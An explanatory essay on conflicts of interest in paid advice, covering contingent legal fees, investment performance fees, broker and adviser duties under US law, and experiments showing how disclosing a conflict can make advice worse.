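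Rule 1.8(a) is meant to make consent more reliable when a lawyer does business with a client. The terms must be fair and reasonable, and the lawyer must put them in writing in language the client can understand. The lawyer must also advise the client in writing to consider seeking independent legal advice, and allow time to get it. The client's signed consent counts only if these conditions are met. Ordinary fee agreements are exempt, but the rule applies when a start-up pays its lawyer in shares. An injured person who agrees to a contingent fee of one third gets no such written advice to consider asking another lawyer, though the claim may be the most valuable thing that person owns.

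### Who could sue without contingent fees

Lawyers defend the contingent fee mainly by arguing that it lets people who could not otherwise pay go to court. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar describe it as payment for three services: the lawyer does the legal work, lends the client the expenses of the case, which can easily reach five or six figures, and insures the client against losing, since a lost case usually costs the client nothing. About 96% of individual plaintiffs in American injury cases pay this way.

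Data from New York support the claim about access. Some lawyers there must file a closing statement for each injury case, showing what the client recovered and what the lawyer took. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, analyzed these statements for 2004 to 2013 and found that the claims came disproportionately from poor neighborhoods. They also found that 84% of cases settled, with almost the same average recovery as litigated cases. This similarity does not resolve the worry about low settlements, because lawyers and defendants choose which cases to settle, and the settled cases may have differed in strength from the litigated ones.

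This access is limited because a lawyer who earns nothing from a loss will be careful about which cases to take. One survey cited by Engstrom and Holland-Stergar found that lawyers had turned away 53% of the injured people who approached them, up from 22% in the late 1980s. Some of those claims were presumably bad, but others were sound and simply too expensive or too small for a third of the proceeds to justify the work. The fee also steers cases towards money, since the lawyer takes a share of the proceeds and earns nothing for getting a hospital to change a dangerous procedure, even if that is what the client mainly wants.

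### What happens when states limit the fee

The best-known test of whether contingent fees encourage weak lawsuits is Helland and Tabarrok's *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (2003). It uses a cross-section of 1992 cases from different states, some of which limited contingent fees, and data on Florida malpractice claims before and after the state introduced a limit in 1985. The 1992 analysis uses a difference-in-differences test, which measures how much the kinds of cases a limit covers differ from other cases, then checks whether that difference is larger in states with a limit than in states without one. This removes some of the differences between states that are unrelated to fees.

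*Give the Lawyer his Cut* (Tabarrok, Marginal Revolution, 2005) reports that in states that limited contingent fees, plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement, against 5% in states where lawyers could take their usual third. Malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the states with limits. In Florida, settlement times rose by 13% in the 300 days after the state introduced its limits. The economists argue that limits push lawyers towards hourly billing, and that a lawyer who bills by the hour has little reason to reject a weak case or finish a strong one quickly.

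Critics disputed the study's explanation more than its data. Giacalone (2005), in *trivializing economics (Tabarrok and Helland)*, objected that the study assumed contingent-fee contracts were efficient just because people had agreed to them. Others doubted that limits on contingent fees lead lawyers to bill by the hour at all. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *More on Contingent Fees* (2005) that nobody would be surprised if banning tips raised waiters' wages, and that the main results were empirical in any case.

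Another possible explanation for the dropped cases is that some lawyers may have accepted sound claims and abandoned them when the costs rose, since, as the table shows, a lawyer with a smaller percentage has less reason to put work into a case. The figures for dropped cases alone cannot distinguish this from poor screening. The delay fits Helland and Tabarrok's account better, because a lawyer trying to save effort would normally settle sooner. Even so, 300 days in one state is a short record, and slower settlements are not necessarily worse.

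Fee limits also seem to reduce the supply of lawyers, though most of the evidence is indirect. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar report that in a 2009 survey, RAND researchers presented hypothetical malpractice cases to nearly 1,000 injury lawyers and found that fee limits made them less likely to say they would accept the cases. An earlier RAND study estimated that California's sliding scale cut lawyers' fees by 46%. The economist Patricia Danzon, however, found in 1986 that fee limits had no systematic effect on the number of malpractice claims. Her test treated every limit alike, including those too high to affect anyone, so it was poorly suited to detecting an effect.

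The case for limiting contingent fees rests on weak price competition. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar found that only 4.4% of 500 injury lawyers' websites gave any information about the usual fee. The percentage has stayed near a third for decades, for both simple car accidents and risky malpractice cases. When Kentucky simplified its court procedures around 1980, the average length of a case fell from sixteen months to five. Clients who paid by the hour saved about 24%, but clients on contingent fees saved nothing. Clients learn the percentage from the signed agreement, but not whether another lawyer would charge less or win more. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar therefore propose that lawyers file closing statements like New York's and that each firm's results be published in searchable form, without client names.

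Proposals to limit fees often come from the businesses that injured people sue. Uber backed a Nevada measure to cap contingent fees at 20%. The state's supreme court kept it off the ballot in January 2025 because the measure's description was misleading. Uber then qualified a California measure to limit fees in car-crash cases, and the state's trial lawyers responded with a measure to increase Uber's liability for sexual misconduct. Each side had raised or set aside more than $75 million. According to CalMatters' *Newsom signs law that lets Uber, attorneys avoid ballot measure fight* (2026), both sides withdrew their measures in June 2026 in exchange for a law that reduces Uber's liability in crashes and tightens background checks on its drivers.

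### Performance fees and the adviser who shares only the gains

A lawyer on a contingent fee loses the time spent on a case that fails, but an investment adviser who takes a share of the profits may lose nothing when the client loses money. Suppose an adviser manages $1 million for 20% of any gain. A safe investment will return 5%, and a risky one has an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 25%. The safe choice earns the adviser $10,000 and leaves the client $40,000 better off. The risky choice earns the adviser either $60,000 or nothing, which averages $30,000, three times the safe fee, while the client loses $5,000 on average.

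Congress restricted this kind of bargain in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 205 generally forbids registered advisers to take a share of the gains in a client's account. They may charge a percentage of the whole account, because that fee falls when the account does. At 1% a year, a gain or loss of $100,000 raises or lowers the fee by $1,000.

In 1970 Congress allowed a second kind of performance pay, mainly for mutual funds. The adviser's base fee rises when the fund beats a suitable market index and falls by the same amount when the fund trails the index by the same margin. Lawyers call this a fulcrum fee. Suppose the index returns 5% and the adviser gains or loses 20% of the difference between the fund's return and the index's. The safe investment leaves the fee unchanged. The risky one adds $50,000 or subtracts $60,000, so choosing it lowers the adviser's fee on average.

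In practice a fund cannot subtract $60,000 from a base fee of $10,000. Contracts therefore limit the adjustment to the same maximum in both directions. With a maximum of $5,000, the risky investment pays the adviser either $15,000 or $5,000, which averages the same $10,000 as the safe one, so the fee no longer discourages the worse choice. An adviser who has already fallen far enough behind to receive the minimum fee has even less to fear from further losses and may still recover with a lucky bet.

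In *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (2003) found this kind of behavior when they compared American funds that charged incentive fees with funds that did not. The incentive-fee funds took more risk, and they increased it after a period of poor performance. They also picked stocks well and had lower expenses, so investors did not necessarily lose by choosing them. Because fund companies decide for themselves whether to use these fees, bolder or more skilled managers may have been more likely to adopt them. But a bolder temperament is a weaker explanation for why managers took more risk after falling behind, which is when the fee gives them the most reason to.

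Wealthy clients can agree to the one-sided version. Since 1985, an SEC rule has let advisers charge "qualified clients" a share of the gains. A 2021 order defined these as clients with at least $1.1 million under the adviser's management or a net worth above $2.2 million, excluding their home, and the SEC adjusts the figures for inflation every five years. The rationale is that such clients can judge the arrangement and bear the losses. Wealth is decent evidence that a client can survive a loss of $250,000, but weaker evidence that they can spot an adviser who is gambling with their money. The exemption lifts only the ban on the fee, so the adviser remains a fiduciary.

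### Why witnesses and auditors may not be paid by result

All of these fees try to align the advisor's interests with the client's, which can be a danger to everyone else. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar quote the writer Walter Olson's complaint that the contingent fee joins lawyer and client in an "efficient assault on the general public". Courts tolerate this in a lawyer because a lawyer is openly an advocate and the other side usually has one too.

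An expert witness has a different job, which is to help the judge or jury reach the truth, whichever side is paying. If a surgeon testifying about whether an operation was careless earned $20,000 for a win and nothing for a loss, admitting a doubt could cost her the fee. Model Rule 3.4(b) forbids lawyers to offer witnesses unlawful inducements, and according to the ABA's comment on the rule, a contingent fee for an expert is improper in most states. The side that calls an expert may pay for her time at a rate that does not depend on the verdict.

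The ban hurts the same people whom contingent fees help. In the 1970s a New York lawyer, Carl Person, argued that it kept clients who could not pay experts in advance from proving their cases. A trial judge agreed, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed the decision in 1977, holding that a state could reasonably fear that contingent fees for experts would encourage false testimony.

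Courts hear evidence from people with a stake in the verdict, including the parties themselves. In *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988), a professor suing his employer testified as his own expert. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit saw no reason to exclude him, because whoever decides the facts can discount such an obvious interest. It is harder to do this with a hired expert. Jurors need an expert because they cannot judge the surgery themselves, so if they heard that her fee depended on winning, they would know which way she might lean but could not tell how far.

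Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors and lenders. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court described a lawyer as the client's confidential adviser and advocate, but an auditor as a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. A bonus for approving the accounts would give the auditor a reason to side with the managers who prepared them. SEC rules therefore treat an auditor as no longer independent if it provides any service to the company for a contingent fee or a commission, even a service unrelated to the audit.

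The company's consent cannot cure this conflict, because the investors bear the risk and nobody can ask all of them for consent. Banning payment by result removes only part of the auditor's stake. The company still pays for the audit, and an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may not be hired again the next year.

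## Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty in American investment advice

The law mostly reserves performance fees for wealthy clients, so an ordinary American investor is more likely to meet an adviser who earns more from selling one fund than another. Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest for twenty years, and two funds hold nearly the same shares. Fund A charges 0.1% a year and pays the adviser $500 for the sale. Fund B charges 1% a year and pays the adviser $3,000. If the shares return 6% a year before fees, the client ends up with about $314,700 in Fund A or $265,300 in Fund B, so the adviser earns $2,500 more by selling the fund that leaves the client about $49,000 worse off.

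The standard for recommending Fund B depends on the adviser's legal status and the kind of client. Registered investment advisers, who mainly charge for advice, are fiduciaries. Brokers, who mainly earn money from transactions, used to follow a suitability rule, but now must follow Regulation Best Interest when they advise ordinary customers.

### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not define an adviser's fiduciary duty. Courts and regulators take much of its content from *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a case about a monthly investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Between March and November 1960, the publisher traded shares it was writing about without subscribers' knowledge. It bought shares in six companies, recommended each one as a long-term investment, and sold its shares within four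 weeks, after the price had risen. It also bet against one company's shares just before telling readers that they were overpriced. Its most profitable trade, in United Fruit, made $10,725. The SEC put the total profit at about $19,700, though the publisher disputed some of the figures.

The SEC wanted a court order requiring the publisher to disclose such trades. Two lower courts refused, because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the SEC did not have to prove intent to harm or actual loss. Congress had passed the Act "to eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias an adviser's recommendations. The study behind the Act had quoted advisers who worried more about unconscious bias than about deliberate cheating. The Court also relied on an older principle that a fiduciary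 can commit fraud by concealing something from the person who trusts him, whatever his intentions. In *Ridgely v. Keene*, a New York case from 1909, a newsletter publisher who took money to promote a company's shares argued that he honestly expected his readers to profit, but the court called his belief "wholly immaterial".

The conflict in *Capital Gains* arose because subscribers who followed the advice needed the price to rise over years, while the publisher needed it to jump within days and could cause the jump with its own recommendation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the publisher had merely profited from the predictable reaction to sound advice. The majority wanted subscribers to be able to judge whether their adviser was serving "two masters".

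An investment adviser who recommends Fund B without mentioning the $3,000 can therefore violate the Act even if he sincerely prefers B and the client loses no money. But the Court required only disclosure and declined to decide whether advisers must stop trading in the shares they recommend. It also noted that criminal cases might call for more proof. The advisers' own association had once gone further, with a code, reproduced in the study, under which advisers should earn only what they charged clients directly.

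### Suitability and the problem of proving a motive

FINRA's Rule 2111 requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that an investment suits at least some investors, that it suits this particular customer, and that a series of trades is not excessive when taken together. Fund B would pass the first two tests easily if the customer wanted a diversified stock fund and could bear the risk. The third test targets brokers who trade repeatedly in an account to generate commissions, so it has little bearing on a single purchase.

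In its published answers to brokers' questions, FINRA says the rule does not require them to recommend the "least expensive" investment. But it also reads the rule as forbidding brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's. Its examples of violations include a broker who chose one product over another for the larger commission, and one who pushed his firm's new share offerings to keep his job. On this reading, suitability is much closer to a best-interest standard than its name suggests.

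Such a violation can be hard to prove. To discipline the broker who sold Fund B, FINRA would have to show that the commission had motivated him, which is close to the inquiry the Supreme Court had spared the SEC in *Capital Gains*. FINRA may have few documents to rely on, because the rule seldom requires brokers to record their reasons. For example, a broker who recommends an ordinary large-company stock usually doesn't have to explain why in writing.

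Since June 2020, FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, has not applied to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest covers. It still applies to recommendations made to customers such as companies and pension funds. An institution with at least $50 million in assets can release the broker from the rule's customer-specific test by confirming that it uses its own judgment, provided the broker reasonably believes the institution can assess the risks.

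### The four obligations of Regulation Best Interest

The SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019. Its text in the eCFR does not define "best interest". A broker complies by meeting four obligations, on disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance.

Besides disclosing conflicts, the broker must tell the customer that he is acting as a broker, what the customer will pay, and whether he can recommend only certain products. The disclosure obligation requires him to do this before or at the time of the recommendation. A customer considering Fund B should therefore learn about both the 1% fee and the payment to the broker.

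The care obligation is the main test of the advice itself. The broker must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing it is in this customer's best interest. If Fund A is also available and holds nearly the same shares, it is hard to see a reasonable basis for recommending Fund B. A regulator can make this case by comparing the two funds, without proving what the broker was thinking.

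The conflict obligation applies to the firm, which must have written policies for finding and handling conflicts. The required response depends on the kind of conflict.

| Conflict | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Fund B's manager pays the firm more than Fund A's | Disclose the conflict or eliminate it |
| Fund B pays the individual broker more | Disclose the conflict and mitigate it, or eliminate it |
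| The firm's brokers may recommend only its own funds | Disclose the limit and prevent it from leading brokers to put the firm's interest or their own first |
| A one-month contest rewards brokers for selling Fund B | Eliminate the contest |

Mitigating a conflict means weakening its influence on the advice. For example, the firm could pay its brokers the same amount for selling either fund, regardless of what the firm itself receives. The ban on sales contests and similar rewards covers only those that are time-limited and tied to particular securities, so a permanently higher commission on Fund B is lawful if the firm discloses and mitigates the conflict, and so is a general sales contest. InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies sales contest restrictions for proposal to align suitability, Reg BI* reports that FINRA confirmed firms could still offer a prize such as a trip to Hawaii for total sales,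 provided that every product counted equally. That contest gives a broker no reason to prefer Fund B to Fund A, but it does give him a reason to sell a fund to someone who should be paying off credit card debt instead.

The duty to mitigate covers only incentives that affect a "natural person", meaning a human broker. If software chose the fund and the firm earned more from fund B, no broker's pay would depend on the choice, so the firm could keep the conflict by disclosing it. The care obligation would still apply to the recommendation. In 2023 the SEC proposed a separate rule for conflicts in firms' prediction tools.

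The compliance obligation requires a firm to write policies for following the rest of the regulation. A firm that writes none has broken the rule even if all its customers bought Fund A.

### What fiduciary duty adds

For a single recommendation, a fiduciary's duty is close to a broker's. The SEC first proposed that an adviser must put the client's interest "first". After an industry group objected, the final 2019 interpretation instead required the adviser not to "subordinate" the client's interest, much like the broker rule's ban on placing the broker's interest ahead. A fiduciary also doesn't always have to recommend the cheapest product. The SEC's example is a private equity fund with high fees, which could suit an experienced client who can take the risk and wants a kind of investment the rest of the portfolio lacks. An adviser would need a comparable reason to recommend Fund B, and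 the $3,000 does not count as one.

The bigger difference is how long the duty lasts. A broker must serve the customer's interest at the time of the recommendation. An investment adviser's duty covers the whole relationship, and an adviser paid a yearly percentage of the account will usually have to keep monitoring it. If Fund A became available three years after the client bought Fund B, such an adviser should consider a switch, while a broker with no continuing role could stay silent. Some people hold both licences and serve the same client in both roles, so the SEC expects them to disclose when they are acting in each role.

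The consent rules for investment advisers are looser than those for lawyers, who must get consent to their conflicts in writing. A client can consent to an adviser's conflict by staying after receiving a brochure that describes it. The adviser does not have to check that the client understood, but he may not rely on the consent if he knew, or should have known, that the client didn't. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until he can explain it. Allianz Global Investors, an asset manager, told the SEC that it had never come across a conflict it could not fully disclose. That may be true, but a client can receive a full description of a conflict and still not know how much it will change the advice.

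The SEC can enforce part of this duty without showing that an adviser was dishonest, because negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's antifraud provisions. Another provision requires proof of intent.

### The Labor Department and retirement savings

Retirement accounts also fall under ERISA, the employee-benefits statute in *Pegram*. It imposes strict duties of prudence and loyalty on fiduciaries, including some people who give investment advice for a fee. Since 1975 the Labor Department has used a five-part test to decide which advisers are fiduciaries. An adviser meets the test if they make investment recommendations, do so regularly, and tailor them to the plan's needs, and if both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the investment decisions.

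The word "regularly" excludes some of the most consequential advice people receive. A worker who retires with $400,000 in a 401(k), an employer's retirement plan, may move all of it into an individual account after one conversation with a broker. The broker earns nothing if the money stays where it is, but he is usually not a fiduciary under ERISA, because he advises only once and so fails the test. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) traces more than a decade of failed rules and lawsuits over this kind of advice.

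The department's 2016 rule would have made most such brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries. To keep their commissions, they would generally have had to sign a contract to act in the client's best interest, which the client could enforce in court. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in 2018 by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had used "fiduciary" in its traditional sense, for someone in a relationship of trust and confidence, and that an ordinary sale does not create such a relationship.

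The department tried again in 2024 with a rule that also covered one-time advice on moving retirement savings. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect. Both struck it down in March 2026, after the Trump administration stopped defending it, as Mealey's reported in *With DOL Dropping Opposition, 2024 ERISA Fiduciary Rule Is Vacated* (2026). The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor restores long-standing investment advice rule* (2026) announced the return of the five-part 1975 test and disclosed no current plans for another rule. In the announcement, Assistant Secretary Daniel Aronowitz repeated the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, arguing that the 2024 rule covered brokers and agents whose customers had no relationship of trust with them. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026), a law-firm update from July, gives the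 same account.

The worker with $400,000 still has some protection. Regulation Best Interest covers a broker's advice on which account to use, and the SEC's fiduciary standard covers an investment adviser's. But Regulation Best Interest applies only to securities, so an insurance agent who persuades the worker to buy a fixed annuity, which is an insurance contract, answers mainly to state regulators.

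### Whether the advice is actually biased

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors with invented portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers were in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some portfolios contained mistakes that were profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others gave advisers a reason to recommend changes, including a well-diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, which was sound but earned an adviser almost nothing. The advisers encouraged the actors to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on actors who already held the index funds. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce errors that so consistently benefited the advisers financially.

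The study cannot show that the advisers knew their advice was bad. Advisers like the Canadians studied by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, who made the same mistakes with their own money, might sincerely believe that a client should leave index funds. The duty of loyalty does little to prevent such advice, because an adviser who owns Fund B himself is not putting his own interest ahead of the client's when he recommends it. He could disclose the $3,000, obtain consent and still cost the client $49,000. The duty of care is more useful because it requires a reasonable basis for the recommendation, and a sincere belief in Fund B is not one. But it helps only if regulators are willing to call a common opinion about investing unreasonable.

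Annuities give clearer evidence about commissions. A variable annuity is an insurance contract whose value depends on the funds inside it, and Americans hold more than $2 trillion in them. Egan, Ge and Tang, in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, report that insurers pay brokers commissions of anywhere from nothing to over 10% of what the customer invests. Products with higher commissions are worse, as measured by expenses and later complaints. Sales were roughly four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. If a broker gave each dollar of commission four times the weight of a dollar to the client, then in the earlier choice between an option worth 100 to the client and one worth 80, any commission above 5 would be enough to sell the worse option.

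Egan and colleagues also found that after the Labor Department proposed its first rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by about half and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. The threat of a fiduciary standard therefore seems to have changed the products on offer as well as the advice, even though the rule did not survive. Because this is a comparison over time, some of the decline may reflect a wider move towards cheaper investments.

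A comparison between states avoids some of that difficulty. Courts in some states treat brokers as fiduciaries under state law, while brokers in other states had only to meet the industry's suitability standard. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying income later. The data cover every sale of one large American firm's annuities from 2008 to 2015, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper. An earlier version of the paper (Bhattacharya and colleagues, revised 2020) found that fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 growing at 5% for twenty years, that would be worth about $13,000. The states may differ in other ways that affect what people buy, and the results come from a single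 firm's products.

### The objections about cost and access

Opponents argue that stricter duties raise the cost of giving advice without improving it. In their 2020 presentation of the study, Bhattacharya and colleagues treat this as the main alternative to the view that a fiduciary duty raises the cost of bad advice in particular. The difference matters because a fixed cost, such as a compliance department, is the same for honest and dishonest firms and may drive out both. In the 2020 revision of the paper, they concluded that the duty worked by directly restraining low-quality advice. In the version published in 2025, they found that fixed costs mattered too, so the opponents were partly right. But in their simulations, each further increase in strictness still improved the quality of advice.

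The objection about access concerns people with little to invest. A 1% annual fee on a $10,000 account brings in $100 a year, which barely covers one meeting, so a fiduciary who charges that way may turn the client down. A commission can make the client worth serving. Biased advice may also be better than none. Suppose the client with $100,000 had no adviser and left the money in a savings account at 2%. After twenty years it would grow to about $148,600, far less than the $265,300 from Fund B, although the savings account is much safer. The SEC defends keeping both brokers and investment advisers partly by arguing that investors should be able to choose how they pay.

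The evidence from annuities does not support the prediction that people lose access. In the 2020 revision, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that fiduciary duty improved returns without reducing the total amount sold. This only partly answers the concern, because small customers could have stopped buying while larger ones bought more. The savings account is also the wrong comparison for a client who would have bought Fund A if the adviser had recommended it.

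If a broker's time with the client is worth $1,000, earning $500 for selling Fund A loses money, so a broker who is no longer allowed to recommend Fund B might stop serving the client. The client would be far better off paying the broker $1,000 directly and buying Fund A, but a $1,000 bill is much easier to notice than a fee of 1% a year. None of the three American standards forbids the $3,000 commission, though some other countries have banned such payments.

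## What happens when a conflict is disclosed: laboratory experiments, clinic trials and the register of payments to doctors

An American broker may keep the $3,000 commission on Fund B if he tells the client about it and his firm weakens its influence on his advice. The disclosure protects the client only if she can work out how far the commission has shifted the advice, and if the advice stays the same after he discloses it. Experiments since 2005 have found problems with how both clients and advisors respond to disclosure.

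### Guessing the money in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advice with a guessing game in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the game in detail. The players were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, some acting as clients and the others as advisors. Clients saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. Advisors could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a figure to the client. A client earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse one, and nothing for an error of more than $5.

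One group of advisors earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the client to be right. The rest earned more the further the client overshot, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Clients of some of these conflicted advisors saw the incentive disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisors also wrote down their private estimates of the jar's value and earned a bonus if they were close.

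| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for a high estimate, undisclosed | Paid for a high estimate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice to the client | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the average gap between the advice and the client's estimate grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could have been due to chance. Clients who knew about the conflict earned less than clients who did not, and their advisors earned more.

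This result is weaker than it looks. The jars held $18.16 on average, and clients' average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so an inflated suggestion often moved a client closer to the truth. Clients earned less with disclosure because their individual estimates were off by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 without it. The differences in earnings were borderline statistically significant. They became clearer when Cain recalculated earnings as if each jar had held the amount unconflicted advisors estimated.

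*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) followed up with a task that people are better at, guessing the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. In the dissertation's version, 261 people took part, each client kept the same advisor for four houses, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisors suggested about $236,000 when they disclosed nothing and $255,000 when they disclosed their incentive. Clients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200, but the extra $14,400 was too small to offset the $19,000 increase in the advice. Clients' earnings fell from $1.37 a house to $0.87. Before each of the last two houses, both sides learned the true price of the previous one, but this did not noticeably help the clients.

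### Why the advice gets worse

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisors' behavior. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an advisor who expects the client to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which an advisor may feel less guilty about giving biased advice because the client has been warned.

Strategic exaggeration cannot explain everything. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that an advisor who cared only about money would exaggerate as much as possible even without a disclosure. The advisors in the coin experiment who disclosed nothing stopped about $3 above their private estimates, so something was holding them back. In one of the 2011 studies, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down, apparently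 because they expected clients to dismiss anything extreme. In another, which supported moral licensing more directly, people judged it less unethical to mislead a client if a disclosure came first.

In the earlier example of an advisor choosing between options A and B, disclosure did not change w, the weight the advisor puts on their own gain. Moral licensing could raise w if disclosing the commission makes the advisor feel less responsible. An advisor with w = 0.5 recommends A, but if disclosure raises w to 0.7, above the threshold of 2/3, the advisor recommends B.

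Clients find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population (281 million at the time) after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted a high answer, another that it came from a person who wanted a low one, and a third that it was random. A fourth read a vague warning, like the ones brokerage firms print, that somebody might be trying to influence them. The students' answers still followed the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a measurable difference.

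### Trusting the advice less and following it more

Disclosure can also change how turning down advice looks. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a patient who declines to join a drug trial. The refusal looks like caution if the doctor has disclosed nothing, but it can look like an accusation if she has just disclosed a conflict of interest.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied this pressure in six experiments with members of the public and students. A chooser picked between two die rolls, A and B, each with its own list of six prizes, after a stranger acting as advisor recommended one. Over 90% of people in pilot studies preferred A. A conflicted advisor won a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B, and most of these advisors recommended B. Some of the conflicted advisors had to write out their incentive word for word on the form they handed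 to the chooser, who usually then decided in front of them. In the first five experiments, choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they could tell without expert help that A was better.

The table gives the share of choosers who took B after an advisor recommended it, for the experiments that compared disclosure with silence.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Advisor discloses |
|---|---|---|
| First, small prizes | 53% | 81% |
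| Second, larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Fifth, choosing in front of the advisor | 28% | 88% |
| Fifth, choosing after the advisor has left | 15% | 59% |
| Sixth, one prize on each list known only to the advisor | 64% | 87% |

Choosers who read a disclosure trusted the advice less, but reported more discomfort about turning it down and a stronger wish to help the advisor. Although the disclosure was meant as a warning, choosers heard it as a request, and Sah and colleagues compare their response to giving money to a panhandler.

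Choosers seem to have given in to the advisor reluctantly, although a generous person could sensibly have chosen B. In the first experiment, choosers who received a disclosure were less pleased with their choice than those who did not, and many choosers changed their minds once the advisor had gone. The case for a generous choice rests on the value of the prizes. In the pilot for the first experiment, people would have paid about $30 for everything on A's list and $11 for everything on B's. One roll wins a sixth of the list on average, so picking B cost the chooser a little over $3 and gave the advisor a roll worth about $5. Someone who cared about a stranger's gain two-thirds as much as their own could accept that trade.

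The small stakes are a bigger limitation. The second experiment was meant to raise them, and it doubled the difference in face value between the two lists, from $15 to $30. But by the pilot participants' own valuations, the difference barely changed ($19 in the first experiment and $18 in the second). A patient deciding about surgery has far more reason to disappoint a doctor than a passer-by has to disappoint a stranger over a gift card. However, the patient may need that doctor again, which is a reason to follow the advice.

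Privacy and time to reconsider reduced some of the pressure. In the fifth experiment, 88% of the choosers who received a disclosure and were advised to take B did so in front of the advisor. When the advisor left and the experimenters let them choose again, only 50% took B. Choosers who made their only decision in private also took B less often, but disclosure still raised the share who took it from 15% to 59%.

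It also helped if somebody other than the advisor disclosed the conflict. In the fourth experiment, 92% of choosers followed a recommendation of B when the advisor disclosed the incentive personally. When the experimenters disclosed it in writing, 72% did so if told that the advisor knew about the disclosure, and 47% if told that the advisor did not. Choosers trusted the advice about equally in all three cases, so the differences seem to come from concern about what the advisor would think of a refusal. Even 47% is only slightly below the 53% who took B in the first experiment, which used similar prizes, when nobody had disclosed anything.

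*Moore* requires a doctor to reveal a research interest while asking for consent. The doctor therefore discloses it in person, which was the form of disclosure that put the most pressure on choosers. Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to imagine being a patient and played them a recording of a doctor who recommended the treatment that paid him more. Those who also heard him disclose the payment trusted him less, and said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing because refusing might imply that he was corrupt. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) examined this fear in four more experiments, three with medical scenarios and one with real money for both sides.

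### Advisors who can refuse the conflict

Advisors in the coin, house and die-roll experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest, but many real advisors can. A doctor, for example, can decline a drug company's dinner. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether having that choice matters. Advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. The client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10.

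In the first of their three experiments, advisors could not avoid the conflict. They earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again made the advice more biased. Advisors overstated the number by an average of 92 when the client would learn how they were paid, and by 29 when the client would not.

In the second experiment, advisors could either accept the conflict and try for $10, or refuse it and earn $5 if the client got the answer right. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict. When advisors knew that the client would hear about their choice, only 33% did. The average overstatement dropped from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who answered correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisors who refused the conflict earned about half as much as those who accepted it, and most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

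The third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, let some of them decide whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisors accepted the conflicted deal, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and about 24% when it was voluntary. Under the voluntary rule, everyone who refused the deal disclosed this. More surprisingly, so did 11 of the 20 who accepted it. Clients who received no disclosure under this rule knew that their advisor had chosen not to disclose. In most markets clients aren't told this, so voluntary disclosure would probably work less well there.

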